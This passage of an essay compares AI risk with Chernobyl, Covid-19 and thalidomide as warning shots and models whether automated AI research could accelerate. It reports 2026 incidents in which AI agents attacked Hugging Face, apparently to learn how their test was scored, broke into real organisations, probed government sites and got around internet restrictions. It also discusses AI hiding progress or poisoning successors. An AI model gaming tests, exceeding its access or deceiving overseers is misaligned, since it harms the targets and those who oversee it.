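Russell's figure of 4,000 is one of several estimates, and most of the deaths it includes are forecasts. Two workers died within hours of the explosion, and 28 plant workers and firefighters died of acute radiation sickness over the next few months. By 2005 doctors had found more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people who had been children or teenagers in the affected parts of Belarus, Ukraine and Russia. Radioactive iodine in milk caused many of these cancers. Surgeons can usually treat the disease, but 15 of the patients had died by 2005.

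Any higher death toll is a calculated estimate. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three governments, forecast up to 4,000 deaths among the roughly 600,000 people with the highest exposure. The World Health Organization added about 5,000 among several million people in less contaminated districts. Cardis and colleagues (2006) forecast about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065 (range 6,700 to 38,000). Greenpeace estimated about 93,000 in the same year.

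The forecasts differ partly because they cover different people. Most also assume that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small the dose is. A common figure is a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. Suppose that 500 million Europeans each received an extra 0.0005 sieverts, about a fifth of what people get from natural sources in a year. The expected number of deaths is then

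500,000,000 × 0.0005 × 0.05 = 12,500

Each person's added risk is 1 in 40,000. About 100 million of those people would die of cancer anyway, so no survey could detect the extra 12,500 deaths. If such small doses do no harm, the true number of extra deaths is close to zero. The United Nations committee on radiation declines to forecast deaths from very low doses because the uncertainty is too great.

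Governments began negotiating new treaties within months of the Chernobyl accident, without waiting for these estimates. The confirmed toll was then about 30. They acted because fallout had crossed their borders and the Soviet Union had not warned them. How strongly governments react to an AI disaster may likewise depend less on the number of deaths than on whether people far away feel at risk.

### New treaties and repaired reactors

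Swedish nuclear workers detected the fallout on 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion and before the Soviet government had announced anything. On 26 September, IAEA members adopted two conventions. One obliges a country to notify others of an accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border. The other sets out how countries can ask for help and provide it.

Five months is very fast for a treaty. The negotiators had a head start because the IAEA had issued voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Few governments had cared much about them. After Chernobyl, officials could turn the guidelines into law without first having to agree on what the problem was.

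Both conventions deal with what happens after an accident. Governments were quick to promise each other information but much slower to let outsiders examine their reactors. They did not adopt a treaty about preventing accidents, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until 1994. It requires countries to separate their nuclear regulators from the bodies that promote nuclear power, which the Soviet Union had not done. Members must also report on their safety arrangements and let other members question them, but the treaty has no penalties.

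Reactor operators acted separately, founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989. It sends engineers from one country to review plants in another, much as the American institute did at home. Reviewers keep their findings confidential, which may make operators franker, but the public has to trust that someone acts on those findings.

The most useful repairs were to the RBMKs themselves. Engineers weakened the effect of steam by adding permanent neutron absorbers and using more highly enriched fuel. They redesigned the control rods so that graphite no longer pushed water out of the bottom of the core, cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12, and added a much faster emergency system. After these changes, losing all the water would raise k from 1 to only about 1.0046. That increase is about 0.7 times the share of delayed neutrons, which is too little to make the reactor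 prompt critical.

The Soviet Union made its RBMK reactors much safer after the disaster but kept running them. The last one at Chernobyl closed in December 2000, more than 14 years after the explosion, and several RBMKs still produce electricity in Russia. None has had a similar accident since.

### What it cost to give up nuclear power

Italy did give up its reactors, although none were RBMKs. In November 1987 Italians voted on three narrow questions: whether the government could overrule local councils that refused a power station, whether councils that accepted one should receive payments, and whether the state electricity company could take part in nuclear projects abroad. Between 72% and 81% voted to repeal each provision. Politicians treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and Italy shut its last reactors in 1990.

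Italy's referendum gave voters no way to support nuclear power with stricter inspections. It was also unrelated to the fault in Chernobyl's control rods, which Italian reactors did not share. France received the same news and some of the same fallout, but it kept building reactors into the 1990s. It already depended heavily on nuclear electricity and had little fuel of its own. The disaster had different effects in these neighbouring countries because their interests and existing commitments differed.

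Giving up nuclear power could cause deaths, because many countries burned coal, oil or gas instead, and the air pollution kills people. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, the economists Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang estimate that the world lost more than 300 million years of expected life to air pollution because reactor building slowed after Chernobyl. If the radiation causes 16,000 cancer deaths and each takes 20 years of life, the total is 320,000 years, so on these numbers the reaction to Chernobyl did about a thousand times as much harm as the radiation.

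I doubt that the ratio is so large. It depends on how many reactors companies would have built without Chernobyl, and American companies had stopped ordering new ones by the end of the 1970s, years before the accident, because of rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand. But even if the true figure were a hundredth of the estimate, air pollution would still have taken more life than the forecast cancers.

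Whether an "AI Italy" would be a failure depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Someone who thinks advanced AI would probably kill everyone would want to abandon at least the most capable systems, and would consider it a failure if the industry only became safer. People who think the risk is small would object that a ban would delay medicines and scientific results. Both have reason to care that a frightened public may vote on whatever question happens to be on the ballot.

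### Covid-19 as a test of slow takeoff

In a slow takeoff, AI would become more capable over years, giving society time to respond along the way. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna questioned whether society would respond well. Her *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) lists three advantages that a slow takeoff should bring: experience with weaker systems, warning signs, and time to agree that there is a problem. Governments had the equivalent of all three before Covid-19, and she argued that most of them wasted the opportunity.

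Health officials had learned from earlier epidemics such as SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003. But plans based on SARS did not transfer well to Covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread. Krakovna expects a similar problem if advanced AI differs from the weaker systems that developers practise on.

Experts had warned of such an outbreak for years, and Western countries had at least a month to watch Covid-19 spread in China. They could have bought protective equipment and prepared to test people, but most did neither. These were cheap precautions against a familiar kind of danger, so governments may do even worse with a danger that is harder to picture.

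Agreement about Covid-19 also came late, and in March 2020 people were still dismissing the disease as no worse than influenza. Krakovna noticed that, ironically, people who dismiss a risk often look prudent while those who want early action look panicked, which also happens in arguments about AI. Waiting for everyone to agree makes the response late, but anyone who acts sooner has to accept looking foolish.

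The researcher Matthew Barnett replied that the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus had no effect on people's lives until it suddenly dominated them. In a slow takeoff, he argued, AI would already be doing a lot of valuable work before the most dangerous period, and it would be as visible to everyone as cars are. Krakovna partly agreed. She thought the response during 2020 resembled a takeoff lasting months, and the world's poor preparation before 2020 was the better guide to a slow one. She also doubted seeing AI at work would make people see the danger. Someone whose household robot had never tried to take over the world might conclude that the worries were overblown.

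Judging by 2026, Barnett was right about visibility, since hundreds of millions of people use AI and newspapers report on its capabilities every week. As Krakovna predicted, this has not settled the argument. Futurism quotes the American vice-president, JD Vance, dismissing concern about AI safety as "hand-wringing", and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, attributing it to "left-wing nut jobs".

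Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that the speed of governments' response to Covid-19 would be fast enough for an AI problem that developed over several years. Governments took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020, which was too slow for a virus that doubled every few days. He also expected developers to learn from failures in weak systems how to prevent failures in strong ones, instead of waiting for a crisis and then rushing to contain it. But he conceded that a slow problem may never produce the sense of crisis that made governments act in March 2020.

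He had also argued that Covid-19 brought new difficulties, such as broken supply chains, while the underlying causes of AI misbehaviour would change little as systems improved. Others answered that governments had failed at things they already knew how to do, and he accepted that the new difficulties did not excuse those failures. They still disagree about whether weak AI systems fail for the same reasons as strong ones. If they do, years of small failures are useful practice, but people may learn the wrong lesson from those failures if strong systems behave well until they can get away with something worse.

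Some governments did learn from a smaller outbreak. In 2015, MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea. The government then changed its rules so that officials could approve diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency, and it had approved a Covid-19 test by early February 2020. Krakovna herself later wrote that governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, though some banned travel after the variant was already spreading at home. Governments seem to handle a problem better when they have already dealt with one much like it.

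### The virus research that continued

After Covid-19 killed millions of people, governments might have been expected to restrict the experiments most likely to start another pandemic. Biosecurity experts were worried even before 2020 about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more lethal or contagious to study it. Pathogens had already escaped from laboratories.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that even a remote chance that Covid-19 came from a laboratory should have been enough to end the riskiest experiments, because few scientists do this work and its benefits have been small. They take no position on whether the virus did come from a laboratory. In August 2025 these experiments continued around the world with little restriction. They note that the United States seemed inclined to stop funding them with public money, but that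 there was almost no international coordination.

Covid-19 is a good example of a warning shot that failed. Nobody doubted which reactor had exploded at Chernobyl, but scientists still disagree about the origin of Covid-19, so a supporter of gain-of-function research can say that a ban would punish a field that did not cause the pandemic. The question of its origin also became a test of political loyalty, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem may be harder to fix now than before the pandemic.

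Covid-19 led to some international action. In May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, the World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic agreement. Negotiators left one of the hardest subjects, how countries share virus samples and the vaccines developed from them, for a later annex. The nuclear notification convention was adopted five months after Chernobyl, but it required much less of its members.

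Yudkowsky and Soares conclude more broadly that a large shock will not automatically make governments act sensibly. They also think an AI warning shot would probably mislead people. In their view, an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster would come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used a chatbot to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might respond that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against such weapons, and the AI race would speed up.

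That could happen, but companies won't be the only ones interpreting the disaster. After Chernobyl, the Soviet delegation gave a self-serving explanation in Vienna, and other experts eventually corrected it. Still, the risk is why anyone who wants limits on superintelligence has to explain the connection before a disaster, when fewer people have an urgent reason to prefer another explanation.

### The intrusions of 2026

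METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently mainly to find out how their test was scored. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic disclosed another case in September. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites. Bhardwaj mentions a case in Australia in which an AI system hacked a government health website.

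The table lists some of the main responses, along with two earlier steps that people could easily mistake for responses.

| 2026 | Step | Link to the intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| June | US government suspends an Anthropic model, then lifts the restriction within weeks | None: it came first |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models for two weeks | Strong |
| August | Anthropic reports pausing its riskier training environments and halting outside cyber tests | Strong |
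| September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | Direct |
| September | OpenAI pauses other training and tool use for its most capable models | Direct |
| September | Federal Trade Commission confirms an inquiry into AI companies | Weak: it had already begun |
| September | Six companies sign a voluntary White House accord | Plausible |
| November | Registration due to open under New York's RAISE Act | None: the law came first |

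The companies' own pauses are the responses most clearly connected to the incidents. Axios reported that OpenAI paused in August and promised to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. The Press Trust of India traced the September pause to an agent that got around restrictions on its internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked the pause to the probing of government sites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It needed nobody's permission, so it could pause this quickly and can resume whenever it chooses.

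It is harder to tell what led to the White House accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. About two weeks before the signing, President Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. There was a great deal of pressure between that statement and the signing, and only some of it was about the intrusions.

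Amodei had published an essay calling on the industry to pace the development of advanced AI, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI had agreed with him. Russell says in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that more than 1,000 researchers at the leading companies had signed a letter warning of enormous risks to humanity. The intrusions probably made these people easier to believe, but the claim that the accord would not exist without the intrusions is still a guess.

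Russell compared a mere slowdown to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants companies to have to show that a system is safe before they release it, as aircraft makers must before their planes carry passengers, and he reads Amodei as asking for the same thing in his essay. The accord does not require this, since a company could ignore its auditor and still release its model.

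The important state laws predate the Hugging Face attack, so they were not a response to it. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York completed its RAISE Act in the spring of 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027. The EU, by contrast, postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until late 2027 and 2028. The law that postponed them came into force two weeks after the attack, but politicians had agreed on the delay beforehand, which shows how little a sudden event can change a law that is nearly finished.

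Voters have also acted, though not necessarily because of safety. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* cites a count of 37 successful ballot measures to restrict data centres, compared with one in favour of expansion. People can oppose a data centre because of electricity prices, noise or water use, so these votes are poor evidence of alarm about rogue AI agents. As in Italy, the ballot question may not match the danger that worried people.

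The suspension in June counts against the unnamed executive's claim. According to Gilman, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release because of the hacking ability it had shown in tests. Officials therefore acted on a forecast of harm, without waiting for a disaster. But they lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later without creating a lasting rule, and the model went back on general sale.

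The events of 2026 also weaken one of Yudkowsky and Soares's predictions. In 2025 they described the response to earlier warning signs as a "collective shrug" and expected that it would not be news when AI systems tried a little harder to escape. The Hugging Face attack was major news and stopped some of the world's most valuable training runs. But by early October it had not led to a new binding national law in the United States, so their pessimism may still prove justified where government action is concerned.

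### When a warning shot is useful

Hinton's own favourite precedent comes from medicine. He wants an authority like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that would require companies to give strong statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before they release it. He told *The Guardian* that big technology companies want society to treat AI as it treated thalidomide, by letting them release it and suing them afterwards.

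Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children, mostly in Europe, around 1960. The FDA had not approved it, because one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence. In October 1962 Congress passed a law that required companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been working on the bill for years, originally out of concern about drug prices, but it had stalled.

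The law did not quite fit the disaster. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, but it wasn't safe. Congress did strengthen safety testing, but it also required proof that new drugs work, because Kefauver's bill already contained that requirement. Yudkowsky and Soares give a darker example. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Governments in a crisis use plans that already exist, so it matters who has written them.

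With thalidomide, the RBMK repairs and the 1986 conventions, people could identify what had gone wrong, someone knew what to do about it, and an organisation was ready to do it. Doctors had connected the drug with the birth defects, Soviet engineers knew how to change a control rod, and the IAEA had its guidelines. For gain-of-function research, there was a cheap and simple remedy, but no agreement on the cause and no international body with the power to impose the remedy.

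The 2026 intrusions only partly meet the first condition. Investigators could reconstruct what the agents did, but they could not inspect a model and find the fault. NASA's engineers, by contrast, traced the probable cause of the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 to wiring near a leaking coolant pipe. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly why it happened.

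The sealed test environments and live monitoring that OpenAI proposed in September would be a partial remedy. They should reduce ordinary break-ins, and the intrusions are a good reason to require them. They would do less to stop a system that tried to evade them. After a warning shot, people tend to make the repairs they already know how to make, so they could leave the more serious problem untouched while believing they had dealt with it.

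Institutions are the easiest part of a disaster response to prepare in advance. A reader of Gilman's essay asked why anyone expects governments to become competent after a disaster if they neglected and underfunded the relevant skills beforehand. South Korea's experience suggests that this worry is justified, because its officials acted quickly in 2020 thanks to rules they had changed years earlier. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Hinton has joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. Governments may well refuse to create one now. But if its supporters draft its rules and inspection procedures, negotiations after the next crisis could start from their text, as the 1986 negotiations started from the IAEA's.

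The same preparation would be useful even if no warning shot came. Waiting for one is a much worse plan, because even the unnamed executive's best case begins with thousands of deaths, and nobody can choose how large the warning shot will be.

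## Does AI research feed on itself in the same way?

How long governments have to prepare depends partly on whether AI research multiplies the way infections and neutrons do. Researchers have turned this idea into a model simple enough to compare with an epidemic or a reactor. The model has a threshold, and published estimates fall on both sides of it.

### A model with one unknown number

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine that AI systems can do every task in AI research and that nobody adds more computer chips from then on. AI can then improve only through better software, which includes algorithms, training methods, data and the tools around a model.

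A toy model starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have doubled the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. Good ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes three, the two researchers need a month and a half and progress speeds up, but if it takes six, they need three months and progress slows down. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

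The general version uses the returns parameter r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If S is the level of software and E is the total research effort so far, then

S = E^r

Because the software does the research, new effort arrives in proportion to S. E therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to S/E, and S grows r times as fast as E. Substituting E = S^(1/r) gives

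growth rate of S ∝ S^(1 − 1/r)

As software improves, growth speeds up if r is above 1, because the exponent is positive, and slows down if r is below 1, because the exponent is negative. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 0.89 times at r = 1.2 and 1.35 times at r = 0.7.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
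|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. In the model, r = 1.2 produces infinitely many doublings in a little over nine months, so something outside the model has to stop the growth before then.

"A thousand times better" needs a unit. Eth and Davidson count a new ability as one doubling if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the old system would. This makes effort proportional to S by definition, and all the uncertainty is in the value of r.

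### Below the threshold, progress continues

An epidemic or a chain reaction dies out if its multiplication factor is below 1, but AI progress continues even if r is below 1. At r = 0.7, software in the model improves without limit. After a while, S grows roughly as time to the power r/(1 − r), or about 2.3, so it rises fivefold every time the elapsed time doubles.

Patients recover and nuclei absorb neutrons, so an epidemic or a chain reaction dies out unless each round of infections or fissions replaces the last. Advances in AI research accumulate, because a better algorithm keeps working after its discoverer has moved on. Growth in AI therefore continues when r is below 1, though it slows, and it accelerates when r is above 1. An epidemic grows when R0 is above 1 and dies out when R0 is below 1.

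Health officials who hold an infection's multiplication factor below 1 can wait for the outbreak to end, but a government that somehow held r below 1 would still face improving AI systems, and they might improve quickly for a time. Eth and Davidson call this case a "fizzle", but in their example with r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. They compare that, very roughly, with the current yearly pace from software and hardware together. The improvement would also start from systems that could already do all AI research.

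Burtsev defines a threshold that is closer to the epidemiologist's. His reproduction number asks whether one extra improvement leads to more improvement later or fades away:

reproduction number = (gain to later research × share of the gain that survives) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

Suppose an improvement could make later research 6% more productive, but only half of that gain, 3%, remains after testing, review and training into the next system. If the improvement also makes further progress 4% harder, the number is 3/4 and the improvement's effect fades. Human researchers still make ordinary progress.

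Feedback can speed up progress even if it fades. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the number never reaches 1, yet the feedback shortens the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74. He chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism, so these figures are not forecasts.

Burtsev also shows why measuring one company at a time could mislead. Two laboratories might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Their combined number would then be 1.1, so together they could sustain a process that neither could sustain alone.

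Exactly exponential growth requires r to equal 1, which seems unlikely to happen by chance. Eth and Davidson suggest that people could produce it anyway by restricting AI research when progress seems too fast and relaxing the restrictions when it seems too slow. During the Covid-19 pandemic, lockdowns and reopenings similarly kept the virus's reproduction number near 1 for long periods in many countries. The comparison holds only if governments can detect changes in AI progress soon enough to react, as they could with hospital admissions.

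### Estimating r from the past

Researchers can estimate r from human research, before AI takes over the work. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research effort. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared this with the number of authors publishing in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4 that includes the threshold.

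Eth and Davidson also collect Epoch's results for other fields. The central estimates of r are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (an optimisation method), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Their own rough estimate for algorithms in general is about 4. Most of these fields have little to do with the language models that now do AI research, and counting authors is a crude way to measure effort. Still, the spread shows that r can differ greatly between kinds of software.

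They then adjust the numbers by judgement. The efficiency data leave out improvements made after the main training, which might double r, and new abilities, which might double it again. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. A fixed supply of chips would make research harder, so they cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2.

As the table above shows, that range allows very different outcomes. If the first doubling takes one month, a thousandfold improvement takes 85 years at the bottom of the range and about three months at the top. Eth and Davidson reluctantly estimated a 30% to 60% chance of an explosion if chips stayed fixed and people did nothing to slow it. Their reluctance seems right, since each of their adjustments is larger than the gap between 1.4 and the threshold.

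### Computing power, training time and people

The hardest objection is that a shortage of computing power may hold research back. Every historical estimate of r comes from a period when researchers got more computing power each year, which they used for experiments as well as for training finished products. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs. If experiments produced most of the progress, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend much of their time waiting for results.

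Cunningham and colleagues show that the gain from better algorithms depends heavily on how algorithms and computing power combine. Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms and T the computing power used for training. If capability equals A × T, an algorithm ten times as efficient gives ten times the capability on the same chips. If capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, and A and T start out equal, the same algorithm adds nothing until there are more chips.

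Some evidence supports the second pattern. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest systems but only 1.5 for small ones. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large systems because their employers were buying more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for algorithms that suited the chips they had, and nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

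Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need. Researchers can sometimes predict the results of large experiments from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also check experiments for mistakes beforehand and stop them as soon as the answer was clear. These replies are sensible, but they work best for discoveries that show up in small models. If an idea helps only at the largest scale, someone still has to test it there.

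Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power to try to estimate how easily laboratories could substitute one for the other. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the results were inconclusive. A better test would be to give research teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. A much cheaper test would be to ask research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

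Training also takes time. If every new system needed a two-month training run, research could produce at most six generations a year. Laboratories could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If each run took 90% as long as the last, any number of runs would, in theory, fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they would fit into eight. But efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to make systems more capable, so growth accelerates less.

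In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord treats the time for one trip around the feedback loop as central. He shows that growth can't head for infinity at a fixed date unless that time quickly approaches zero, though growth can be faster than exponential without this. Burtsev finds a related limit. If an improvement's reproduction number is 2 and the loop takes six months, its effect can double no faster than every six months, however much money and staff the laboratory adds. The loop time limits the speed of growth, as the interval between cases does in an epidemic and delayed neutrons do in a reactor.

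People also limit the pace of research for as long as some tasks need them. If AI did 95% of research tasks instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 20 times as fast. AI may also improve some parts of a system much more than others. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back.

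Their model also separates narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones that are useful in the wider economy. AI systems learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Research on algorithms could therefore accelerate while most other work changes slowly, although a narrow system might also discover a method that makes AI better at everything.

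The software-only model leaves out the money that better AI earns, which AI companies can spend on more chips and data. This could make growth faster, but the loop is slower because chips and power stations take time to build, and local opposition can stop construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled after such opposition in the first quarter of 2026.

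Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* adds some of these limits to the simple model, including how far software is from its ceiling and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. This makes the model more realistic, but it also adds numbers that nobody has measured well.

### How strong the feedback is now

People still do much of AI research, so doubling the quality of the software does not yet double the research effort. If effort grows as S^φ, where S is software quality and φ is 1 when AI does all the research, the condition for acceleration is r × φ > 1. If φ is only 0.5 today, an r of 1.4 is not enough, because the product is 0.7.

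Cunningham and colleagues estimated something equivalent in September 2026. To get r, they noted that algorithmic efficiency had been tripling each year while researchers and computing power had also been roughly tripling. This gives r = 1, which is at the threshold.

For φ, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests into one scale. Multiplying the computing power used for training by 2.7 raises a system's score by about 6.5 points, and they assumed that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient does the same. For φ to reach 1, a 6.5-point gain would in turn have to multiply research effort by 2.7, an increase of about 15% per point.

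They estimate that the real figure has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. With these numbers, φ is about 0.56, so a doubling of algorithmic efficiency now adds roughly 50% to research effort instead of 100%.

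They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for acceleration to sustain itself, but it seems to be getting stronger. This is the best estimate available, but it is very rough. METR (2026), which employs two of the authors, describes the calibration as "very loose" and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The 9% is probably too high. The fourfold gain was self-reported by Anthropic's staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2% to 4% per point. Anthropic's staff also reported how much faster they do their own tasks, not how much faster research as a whole moves, and research needs experiments as well as labour. The calculation also combines a productivity figure from the report on Claude Mythos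 Preview with a different model's test score.

But 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the latest models may add more per point than the earlier ones did. The other inputs are uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of training, improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only triples, r rises to about 2.1 and the return needed for acceleration falls from 15% per point to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. That combination is unlikely because AI labour in research has also grown very fast, but the conclusion deserves little confidence if one published estimate can change it.

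Most of the other evidence comes from the developers. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the lines of code each engineer adds to the company's software per day rose eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. The comparison of research decisions is more informative, because people might have to keep choosing what to try next if AI could not do it well, and extra lines of code do not necessarily make the next model better.

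OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that OpenAI thinks the agents are worth paying for, but it doesn't measure how much they speed up research. A laboratory could spend 100 times as much on agents and make only twice the progress, or less.

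An independent test had less impressive results. METR used a public contest in which programmers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, contestants made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, on each 1% gain, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to try to improve an entry that people had already refined. An agent that spent the full amount would need a gain of about 4% to match the human cost per 1% gain. So far AI agents have made only small contributions to the contest.

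Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it will fill baskets quickly at first and then stop, and a bigger budget will not help much. An agent's early successes are therefore weak evidence of how much it can eventually improve the algorithm. A new robot with a longer reach would start the process again, so the important question is whether the improvements an agent finds help anyone build a better agent.

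Forecasters disagreed before most of this evidence existed. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra chips, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with an exceptional record, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast concerns something different, because a system could build its successor without progress getting any faster.

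Developers could reduce much of this uncertainty by publishing what they spend on researchers, on experiments and on running AI systems for research. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on the last of these. Eth and Davidson want companies to promise not to push the field's software progress past some limit, such as five times the recent pace, unless they have taken specified precautions. Outsiders could not check such a promise without these spending figures.

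### The four processes side by side

The table compares the three historical processes with AI research. The influenza column uses the example with an R0 of 2 and three days between rounds of infection.

| | Influenza, 1918 | First reactor, 1942 | Chernobyl, 1986 | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What multiplies | Infected people | Neutrons | Neutrons, helped by steam | Research effort, through better software |
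| Threshold | Each case causes one more | k = 1 | k = 1, with runaway growth above about 1.0065 | r × φ = 1; progress slows below it but continues |
| Doubling time | About three days at first | One to two minutes (accounts differ) | About a second during the surge, by later calculation | Six to eight months for algorithmic efficiency, with people still doing much of the work |
| Could anyone calculate the threshold beforehand? | No | Yes, from measurements | Partly, but the operators did not know the danger | Not yet |
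| Time left to respond | Weeks | Minutes | Seconds | Months at present; possibly much less later |
| What stops growth | Too few people left to infect, and fewer contacts | Control rods | Destruction of the core | Harder problems, or shortages of chips, data or people |
| Can it act against people who try to stop it? | No | No | No | Possibly, if systems become capable enough |

The row of doubling times is the easiest to misread because AI capability has no natural unit, so anyone who measures it has to choose a scale. Infections and neutrons can simply be counted, and twice as many infected people can infect roughly twice as many others, as long as enough people remain susceptible.

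The Epoch index rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training computing power, so it climbs in a straight line when computing power grows exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, and on that scale the same systems improve exponentially. Their choice of scale is safe because their condition for acceleration is the same on either one. But the shape of a capability chart depends on the scale, and may reflect the scale more than the feedback.

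The same caution applies to the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. An increase from one-hour to two-hour tasks may help a laboratory a lot if it lacks engineers but hardly at all if it lacks good ideas for experiments, so these doublings aren't comparable to doublings of infections.

The time left to respond to AI is also less secure than it looks in the table. Responders now have months because training runs, human review and experiments take time, and companies have strong commercial reasons to shorten all three.

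Eth and Davidson warn that if a misaligned AI system, one with aims its developers did not intend, were doing the research, it could "poison" the development of its successors. It might pass on its own aims or hide how quickly the research was progressing. They propose precautions including monitoring AI systems inside the company and requiring outside approval for the most important decisions. Both would have to be working before AI systems did most of the research.

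## What historical comparisons can and cannot show

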